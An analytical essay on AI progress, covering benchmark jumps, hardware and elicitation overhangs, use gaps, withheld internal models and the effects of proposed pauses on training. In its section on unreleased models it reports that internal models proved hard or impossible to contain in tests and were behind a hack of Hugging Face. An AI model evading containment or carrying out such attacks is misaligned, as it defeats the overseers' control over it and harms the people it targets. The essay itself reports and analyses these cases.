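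The most abrupt recent improvement was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must work out by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

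A rise like this doesn't necessarily mean that general capability jumped. On the first ARC-AGI test, a gain of ten points on the ECI is enough to raise a score from 25% to 72%. If ARC-AGI-3 is equally steep, going from 1% to 70% takes about 27 points. Judging by Anthropic's similar index, that would be 21 months of progress at the company's pace before Opus 4.5, but only 11 months at its faster pace since. The remaining three months could easily be explained by a steeper test, or by developers working harder on this kind of puzzle after the test drew attention to it.

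GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when the testers used software adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than it scored without that software. Closing this elicitation gap looks like a jump on a graph, even though the model is the same. Two scores eight months apart also can't show whether models improved gradually in between.

### Scales without equal units

All of these comparisons rely on a scale, so they are open to Gregory Lewis's objection that no scale of AI capability has equal units.

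Lewis's most specific challenge is to the acceleration of 2024. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. These tests separate strong models from slightly weaker ones about one and a half times as sharply as older tests do. An index that increasingly relies on them could show acceleration even if models improved at a constant rate.

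METR's tasks also fall into two groups. The easiest quarter are very short, and the rest are longer and probably separate models more sharply. Growth in time horizons sped up at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore share a distortion, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence of acceleration. WeirdML, the measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a single test that separates models less sharply, which is what we would expect if Lewis's explanation is right. Lewis calls the evidence for that explanation far from conclusive.

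A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. Lewis found that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Taken to its limit, the objection makes the question of smoothness almost empty. Suppose that a measure $x(t)$ rises throughout, and that only the order of its values means anything. One can then relabel each value by the date at which the measure reached it:

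$$f(x(t)) = t.$$

Progress is a perfectly straight line on the new scale, but a change of scale can straighten any steady rise or curve any straight line.

Some claims hold even if a scale's units are unequal. Changing the scale does not alter which of two models is better, when a model first reached a given level, or how many months a rival took to match it. The plateau that Ge and colleagues proposed also fails on any scale, because horizons have reached 12 hours, above its ceiling of five. Forecasts that name a scale in advance, such as Cotra's, remain informative too. Someone who predicts 24 hours by December and sees 27 has learned that progress was predictable on that scale.

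The measured size of a small jump depends heavily on the scale used. The claim of "six months of progress in two" assumes that Anthropic's index had been rising in equal steps, and a slightly different scale could turn Mythos's four-month lead into one month or eight. The acceleration of 2024 also depends on the scale, but less so. Forecasters who used METR's scale did better if they allowed for a faster trend, but it remains uncertain whether AI itself began to improve faster.

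Lewis thinks money is perhaps the least bad measure, since a dollar of revenue is the same size everywhere. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth could have accelerated this way without either OpenAI or Anthropic growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company triples its revenue every year and another, starting with a tenth of the total, grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

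## Whether overhangs build up while companies compete

If companies adopt every improvement as soon as it is profitable, unused potential should never grow large. That has been roughly true of computing hardware, which was plentiful in 2022 and scarce by 2026. It is less true of trained models, because researchers have sometimes taken years to draw out abilities that seem to have been attainable earlier. Competition has also led companies to improve their models faster than customers learn to use them and, lately, faster than the companies can make them safe to release.

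### From spare chips to a shortage

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the world had far more computing hardware than AI developers were using, Steve Newman writes in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and developers could use similar chips to train language models. Chip plants could also switch from other products to making these chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

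This was a hardware overhang, but an overhang leads to a jump only if somebody can use it quickly, and nobody could have used this one all at once. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew by about 70% a year. The computing power in the largest training runs rose more evenly, by four to five times a year, and the combined measures of capability changed speed in 2024, not in 2023.

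By spring 2026 most of the spare computing capacity was in use. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that leading AI companies feared they had spent too little on computing, only months after talk of an AI bubble. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that heavy users of Claude were complaining of reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Rental prices are better evidence, because if many chips were idle, their owners would be undercutting one another. Rents for the H100, a four-year-old Nvidia chip, had been falling but began to climb, and Epoch AI put the year's rise in the hourly price of AI chips at about 30% by May.

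Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens (fragments of words) the world's chips can produce grows 3.4-fold each year, while the number AI companies process grows about tenfold. At those rates, demand nearly triples relative to supply every year. The comparison is rough, because a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and better software keeps reducing the computing each token takes. The same estimates imply that the newest Nvidia chips alone could have handled all the world's AI traffic in late 2025 if requests were short or medium-length. The shortage is clearest for coding agents, which work through very long inputs.

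More money can't end the shortage quickly. Upgrading a chip plant takes about two years, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time for Hyperion, a giant data centre that Meta is building, at four to five years.

When one company has spare chips, a rival will rent them. Elon Musk's xAI built a data centre called Colossus 1 in record time and then couldn't use it. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the whole site, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data centre. Idle chips earn their owner nothing, so commercial pressure closes this kind of overhang well.

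By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six, so between 20% and 40% were not yet in use. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complaining that he had no "warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings with power ready for chips. Fast growth always leaves some chips uninstalled, and their owners can't start using them at will.

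A larger reserve consists of chips that are busy with something else. The five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest did jobs such as choosing posts for Instagram feeds, generating images and running smaller companies' models. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the total. If a company of that size could suddenly rent every AI chip in the world, its computing power would grow seven- to tenfold. OpenAI's has been growing about fourfold a year, so the jump would be

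$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 4} \approx 1.4 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4} \approx 1.7$$

years of growth in computing power. No company could outbid everyone else for everything, so the real figure would be smaller, although a company could add to it by moving its own chips from customers to a single training run. The reserve is also shrinking. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

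As long as large training runs remain legal, spare hardware alone is unlikely to cause a jump of several years. The exception is Byrnes's scenario, in which a new method suddenly needs far less computing power.

### Getting more out of a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text, which has traditionally been the most expensive part of its training. The resulting "base model" can often do more than its outputs show.

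A model can do more if it writes out its reasoning. When it must answer a maths problem immediately, it has to do the whole calculation in one go. If the prompt contains a few worked examples, the model writes out its own steps and can build each one on the last. Researchers also train models to use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The model writes a request, and a program carries it out and returns the result. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

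Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of a new technique. If a model without the technique would need a larger amount $C'$ to reach the same score, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is

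$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

For example, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model on a set of school maths problems by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google had trained both on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters. The prompt was therefore worth roughly a ninefold increase in training compute (540/62). It required no further training, but answers took up to ten times as much compute to produce.

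Toolformer, a small model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing to train. Training Toolformer to use the tools added only about 0.1% to the computing used in its original training. The tools, which included a translator, did not significantly improve its translation.

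Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. They took their data from other researchers' papers and didn't have much confidence in any single figure.

A compute-equivalent gain also depends on how much computing power helps with the test in question. If a tenfold increase in computing raises the score by $b$ points, a technique that adds $\Delta$ points has a gain of

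$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\Delta/b}.$$

An improvement of 20 points is worth a factor of 100 if $b$ is 10, but a factor of 10,000 if $b$ is 5. This may be why some of the estimates are so large. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions, and none on many other tests. We can't use a figure like that to work out how many years of general progress a technique is worth.

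Competition should close elicitation gaps fairly quickly, because anyone with access to a model can try new prompts and many people can afford to build tools around it. But each new base model can open another gap. Davidson and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting usually helps large models more than small ones, and that many techniques work only once a model is big enough. They therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches a capability level they consider dangerous. Elicitation gaps were still appearing in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with adapted software.

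### Did reasoning training sit unclaimed for years?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but researchers had published many of the ingredients by 2022. Davidson and colleagues describe several of them. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", and Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to judge which of 100 attempted solutions to a maths problem was most likely to be right. Wei and colleagues introduced step-by-step prompting in 2022, and Huang and colleagues then improved a model by training it on chains of reasoning it had written itself.

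Combining such ideas produced a large gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models achieved a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on three tests of science and mathematics. An early OpenAI reasoning model outperformed 62% of human competitors on programming-contest problems, compared with only 11% for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*.

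Companies had good reason to want this sooner. The computing to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so a technique that could replace a tenfold increase in training compute would have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest training runs were taking about a year and a half to grow tenfold. If the technique really was available from 2022, rival companies failed to use it for about two years. This is the hardest case for Christiano's argument, and it looks like one of Yudkowsky's "secrets".

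One defence of Christiano is that the base models of 2022 were too weak. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 64 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of producing at least one success that training can reward. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%. Much of the overhang may therefore have appeared only as base models improved in 2023 and 2024. Applying the later training methods to a base model from 2022 would show how much of the overhang already existed then.

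The right ingredients also look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. In 2022 and 2023 researchers were trying tree searches, teams of cooperating agents and databases where a model could look up text, and a manager could not have known which idea deserved the most money. This explains the delay, but it also partly supports Yudkowsky's view, because the investors in Christiano's argument can pay only for gains they can foresee.

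After OpenAI showed that the method worked, its competitors moved quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Christiano would expect this, because companies were spending their money where it now bought the most capability.

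Competition probably did not prevent an overhang here, but it seems to have kept the overhang small. The investment model allows for a surprise as large as this tenfold gain in a fast-moving field, and the gain is far smaller than a ten-year jump. If no one had found the method until 2026, the jump would probably have been bigger, because base models would have been much larger by then and gained more from it. With more companies searching, an overhang like this has less time to grow.

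### Abilities that customers leave unused

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimates the use gap from how much reasoning people use in ChatGPT. A reasoning model generates more reasoning text for harder requests, and OpenAI counted that text. Among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan, those at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. They sent more messages, and each message used almost three times as much reasoning. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Among active users at businesses that pay for ChatGPT, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning.

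These figures compare users with one another, which OpenAI admits is an imperfect substitute for comparing what people do with what the models can do. Light users aren't necessarily underusing the models, just as typical motorists aren't underusing their cars because taxi drivers cover many times the distance. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) instead defines the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. That is closer to what matters for the economy, but counting reasoning does not measure it.

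The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that there is much stored-up value. He argues that if people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, it hasn't changed their lives (quoted in Willison 2026). To him, talk of a gap then seems like a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks "clear product-market fit". His argument may well hold for casual users, since he notes that at least 90% of ChatGPT's users don't pay. It is less convincing for work that AI can take over from start to finish. Demand for coding and other agents grew so fast that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

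Even among programmers, who have adopted AI faster than most, much of the gain disappears before it reaches customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

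| What the study counted | Level after adopting the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. As an illustration, give AI output $A$ and human effort $H$ equal weight in producing finished work $Y$:

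$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If both start at 1, doubling $A$ raises finished work by 21%. Making $A$ infinite raises it by only 26%, because human effort then limits how much gets finished. Further progress depends on reducing the work people do at the later stages. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer advised companies to look for the places where staff spend too much of their time.

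The study also found more new apps in the big app stores but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, so it could miss much of the benefit.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the same reasoning to society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the timing of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for them. Part of the apparent use gap may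 therefore exist because models don't yet have the ability needed. For example, a model that does well on programming tests may be no use for the rest of a programmer's job.

Competition tends to widen the use gap, because companies can improve a model faster than their customers can reorganise. Suppose a hospital takes two years to rebuild its work around a new model. If time horizons double every seven months, the model's horizon will by then be about a tenth of the best available. If they double every 3.6 months, the same two-year delay leaves it at about a hundredth. AI companies try to narrow the gap with training courses and easier products. But the shortage of chips makes this harder, and Epoch AI expects the price of the largest models to rise while everyday users move to smaller ones.

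When the hospital finally changes over, its staff get two years of improvements at once, which can feel like a jump.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

In November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models "far more powerful" than the ones they have released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

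The sources were anonymous and did not quantify the gap. But the companies' unreleased models have already produced public results. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were behind a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Withholding models can make smooth progress look like a jump. Let $I(t)$ be the time horizon of a company's best internal model, growing at a steady rate $r$. If the company releases each model after a delay $d$, the public horizon is $P(t) = I(t-d)$, and it grows at the rate

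$$r\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t}\right).$$

If the delay before release is constant, the public sees the same curve a little later. If the company stops releasing models, the delay grows by a month every month and public progress stops. When releases resume, the delay shrinks and the public sees the missing progress all at once. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the first release after an 11-month pause would raise the public horizon about eightfold in a day, although the company's staff would have seen nothing unusual. By AI Impacts' method, this would not be a discontinuity, but anyone who had taken the pause as a sign that AI was slowing down would be badly surprised.

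Commercial pressure can widen or narrow the release gap. It narrows the gap because a model that customers can't use brings in no sales, and a rival may release something similar first. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which would close the gap for the wrong reason. If several companies held back strong models and one released its model, the others might follow within weeks, and the best publicly available models would suddenly become much more capable.

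But the race also widens the gap by speeding up research. If a company tests a model for six months before releasing it, its internal frontier advances by a factor of 1.8 if the doubling time is seven months, and by a factor of 3.2 if it is 3.6 months. A company may also want to withhold a strong model so that rivals can't train their own models on its outputs. While chips are scarce, serving a very large model to the public leaves fewer for research.

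OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a model even when this was costly, but added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company uses its models itself. This internal use can cause harm even while the best public models aren't improving.

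## Whether a pause in development would be followed by a jump

While AI companies compete, they use most spare chips within months. A government ban on large training runs would remove that pressure, and unused potential could build up until the ban ended. Some people who worry about a sudden catch-up afterwards argue that developing AI sooner is safest.

### The argument for moving early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, would be safer than a sudden one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the same essay that many at the company wanted AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow, partly because an early arrival would mean "less of a compute overhang" (quoted in Hadshar and Lintz, *Short timelines and slow, continuous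 takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, 2023).

If the first AGI needs nearly all the computing power anyone can afford, its developers can't immediately build a much larger one or run millions of copies. They can do both if the first AGI arrives ten years later, after chips have become cheap and plentiful.

Hadshar and Lintz, who did not work at OpenAI, tried to state its argument as strongly as possible without fully accepting it. They concede that if takeoff is slow, a later AGI would be better because people would have more time to prepare. But they argue that delay makes a slow takeoff less likely. A moratorium on large training runs would add directly to the overhang. Companies would also find it harder to coordinate once the few Western leaders, most of which took the risks seriously, had more competitors. They also argue that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before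 it, because safety researchers then have stronger systems to study. A leading company might therefore make AI safer by using up the overhang, even if AGI came sooner as a result.

Some of this has held up. Competition did use up most of the spare chips, and Chinese companies are now only months behind. But people in the industry have become more willing to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

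OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with its argument. In February 2024, a year after the essay, newspapers reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In 2025 the company made computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion. If plentiful chips make takeoff faster, a company that wants a slow takeoff should not try to increase the supply.

One defence is that new chips create no overhang if developers use them as soon as they leave the factory. Progress would then stay continuous, but it would be faster, and Altman had promised a slower takeoff. Critics suspect that OpenAI wanted to build AGI quickly anyway and found a reason afterwards. If they are right, that would be a reason to distrust the company, but the overhang argument could still be correct.

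A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's essay raised the more basic objection that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of a takeoff depends mostly on the technology. If Yudkowsky is right that AI has a critical point, using up spare chips early would mainly bring that point closer.

### How much progress could a pause store up?

In an online debate about overhangs, one commenter estimated how much larger the biggest training run could be after a three-year pause. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card ran AI models about four times as fast as the card before it, so three more generations would bring a 64-fold improvement. The commenter assumed that algorithms would improve by at least as much, and that companies would be willing to double their spending every year:

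$$4^3 \times 64 \times 2^3 = 32{,}768.$$

The hardware figure is too high. It requires a new generation every year, but the RTX 4090's successor took more than two years to arrive and cost more.

Measured trends give a smaller total. The computing power in the largest training runs, which reflects both better chips and bigger budgets, has been growing four to five times a year. A common estimate is that better algorithms add another factor of three. Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Over three years it would grow by a factor of between

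$$4^3 \times 3^3 \approx 1{,}700 \quad \text{and} \quad 5^3 \times 3^3 \approx 3{,}400.$$

Both calculations assume that the pause does not affect their inputs, but investors would probably put less money into chips and research if nobody could train a large model. The table shows how much this matters. Its last column converts each total into years of progress at the recent rate of about 13.5-fold growth in effective compute a year.

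| What happens during a three-year pause | Growth in available training compute | Gain from algorithms | Total | Years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's estimate | 512-fold | 64-fold | about 32,000-fold | about 4 |
| Recent trends continue | 64- to 125-fold | 27-fold | 1,700- to 3,400-fold | 3 |
| Every input grows at half its usual rate | 8- to 11-fold | 5-fold | 40- to 60-fold | 1.5 |
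| Only chips improve, doubling in value for money every two years | 2.8-fold | none | 2.8-fold | 0.4 |

Only the commenter's estimate would put AI ahead of its old trend. In the other three cases, AI would at most return to that trend, so AI Impacts would count no discontinuity. Progress after the pause would still be unusually fast if developers used up the stored potential quickly.

Let $D$ be the length of the pause in years, and $s$ the fraction of the usual progress that the inputs make while it lasts. The pause then stores up $sD$ years of progress. If developers use this up over $w$ years while making new progress at the usual rate, they advance at

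$$1 + \frac{sD}{w}$$

times the usual speed. After a three-year pause in which inputs grew at half their usual rate, AI would advance at 2.5 times the usual speed if catching up took a year, and at seven times if it took three months.

Developers are unlikely to catch up within a few weeks of a pause ending. A large training run takes months, and companies have to connect the chips and fix the faults that appear at each new size. Some improvements also depend on earlier ones, because researchers learn from one model how to build the next. Developers began using the hardware overhang of 2022 straight away, but took about four years to use it up. They would probably move faster after a pause, because they now have far more money and experience.

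How much potential progress builds up during a pause depends partly on its length. Chip plants take about two years to upgrade, so most of the capacity to make chips during a short pause already exists or is being built. A six-month pause would therefore hardly reduce the supply of hardware. But over several years without large training runs, companies would cancel orders and fewer students would enter the field.

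Some opponents of a pause expect it to create little overhang. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid growth in investment is driving AI forward and that investors are easily frightened, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter". Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips, roughly as in the table's last row. wolajacy objects to a pause because superintelligence might never arrive, while OpenAI argues that it would arrive too suddenly, and the same pause can't have both as its main result.

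### The price of waiting

A catch-up period costs time with stronger systems. Another commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's essay guessed that a six-month pause would give people six more months with AI at its current level, but three fewer months with AI at a higher level. This is the case where $s$ is one half. In general, if progress catches up immediately, a pause of length $D$ gains $D$ at today's level and loses $sD$ at the levels that AI then skips. The exchange is worthwhile if

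$$\frac{\text{value of a month with stronger AI}}{\text{value of a month with today's AI}} < \frac{1}{s}.$$

If recent trends continued through the pause, $s$ would be 1, and the pause would lose more than it gained whenever stronger systems were more useful to study than today's. If only chips improved during the pause, $s$ would be about 0.13, and the pause would lose more than it gained only if a month with stronger AI were worth more than seven months with today's. A third commenter thought that a month of alignment research during takeoff was worth ten beforehand, in which case nearly any pause would lose more than it gained.

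The comparison counts only work that needs stronger systems. Governments could also use a pause to write laws, negotiate treaties and set up inspections, none of which requires a more capable model. The comparison also assumes that developers would catch up immediately, which is the worst case for a pause. If they took as long to use up the stored progress as they would have taken to make it without a pause, nobody would lose any time with stronger systems.

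### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched for precedents in several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' survey of past technologies and from a database of costs and production. A clear example would show steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause such as a law or a war, and then rapid growth back to the old trend, driven by inputs that had kept improving during the pause.

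He found one partial match. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, at the start of the Second World War. No one set a new record until 1947, and there was no significant progress until 1963, when the record began rising very quickly for two years. Engineers had kept improving engines during the war and had developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, and a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963.

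Even in this case, the record did not quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. Heninger also notes that few people had much reason to spend money on breaking it. The most expensive record-breaking cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most, and if speed on land had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier. This is close to Christiano's argument that competition prevents overhangs from growing, but competitors can't prevent an overhang while a law forbids them to use what they have.

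Progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern better. It followed a trend, paused and then quickly returned to the trend, but the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one significant change, while the fourth needed three at once. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when physicists found a new one. These are examples of the thresholds that Yudkowsky describes, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a government stops a technology and later allows it again.

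Prohibition is a closer parallel to a government ban. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while American factories became much more efficient and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

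He offers three explanations for the lack of examples. First, governments rarely remove a restriction completely. In 1974 American scientists temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the strict guidelines that followed kept some of the limits. Second, a ban discourages investors and drives skilled people into other fields, and they may not return when it ends. Third, manufacturers have less reason to improve an input if one of its biggest buyers has stopped using it.

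Heninger adds that people don't usually expect this kind of catch-up in other fields. Nuclear power stations were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could make construction ten times cheaper. If they reasoned as people do about an AI overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and predict that the cost would fall by a factor of a million.

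The search is useful evidence against the idea that a pause normally leads to a jump, but it is not strong evidence that a pause would be safe. Heninger doesn't count how many of the trends paused because of an outside cause. If only five did, and none fully caught up, the true rate of catching up could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that none of the five would catch up. Two of his explanations also depend on politics and investors. They suggest that governments seldom create the conditions for a jump, but a government might do so if it banned large training runs for exactly three years and then lifted every restriction.

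Heninger concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause, if it resumed at all, but that an overhang is plausible enough to take seriously.

### Which inputs would a pause stop?

The explanation that demand for the input would fall is weaker for AI, because chips have many other uses, from video games to Instagram feeds, and AI developers would still need them to serve customers. If a government banned only training, companies could keep buying chips, use them to serve customers, and move many of them to training on the day the ban ended.

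A ban on only the largest training runs would also let most research continue. Engineers could look for better algorithms using small models, build better tools around existing models and make those models cheaper to run. By the estimates above, algorithms supply about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute. Under a fixed cap, AI would therefore keep improving at about two-fifths of its usual pace while unused computing power built up. After three years, a company that broke the cap could gain about 1.7 years of progress over rivals that obeyed it. The temptation to break the cap would grow every year, and a jump could come during the pause as well as after it.

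The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would impose a pause of this general kind. The bill would immediately stop work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. GPT-4 probably took about twice that, so the limit is far below the current frontier. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces "long odds" in Congress.

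Besides capping training, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with at least one of six warning signs. One sign is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, according to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can already automate such research, so Reason argues that the bill would outlaw existing systems. If so, researchers would lose their best tools, and algorithms would improve more slowly during the pause.

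The bill also makes a sudden return to full speed less likely. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. This fits Heninger's observation that temporary bans tend to leave permanent rules behind. Regulators could use those rules to spread the catch-up over several years, for example by raising the limit on the size of training runs by a fixed factor each year. But the bill does not stop factories from making chips, so regulators would have to resist pressure from companies with more and more hardware they could not use for training.

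Sanders had proposed stopping a different input in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction and upgrading of data centres, and only a later law that expressly ended the moratorium could lift it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Companies could still train models of any size on the chips they had already installed, so the frontier would keep moving for a while. A sudden jump after the moratorium would be unlikely, because companies would first have to build the missing data centres. Even the fastest take months to build, and making up for several years of lost construction would take much longer. The main risk is that developers would install their chips in other countries during the moratorium.

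Other proposals would slow development without stopping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that AI companies use to make models more capable, and having auditors check how the companies use it. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

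This plan would also create an overhang. A company that went from 15% back to 64% would have 4.3 times as much computing power for research, possibly within days. For a company whose computing power grows fourfold a year, that is about one year of growth, the same length as the delay the limit was meant to produce. Raising the limit gradually would avoid the surge.

| Policy | Large training runs | Research on better methods | Chips and data centres | What developers could catch up on afterwards |
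|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest runs | Stop | Continues | Continue | All the growth in computing power |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stop | Continues on smaller systems | Continue | The same growth, but only as fast as regulators allow |
| Data centre moratorium | Continue on existing chips | Continues | US construction stops | Little that they could use quickly |
| Limit on computing for research | Slow down | Slows down | Continue | About four times as much computing power for research |
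| Halt to all of these | Stop | Stops | Stop | Very little |

The policies that would leave the least room for a jump afterwards are the hardest to carry out. A complete halt would have to cover chip factories in several countries and stop researchers from testing ideas on small computers. A cap on large training runs is much easier to check, because those runs need enormous data centres, but it leaves room for the largest jump once it is lifted.

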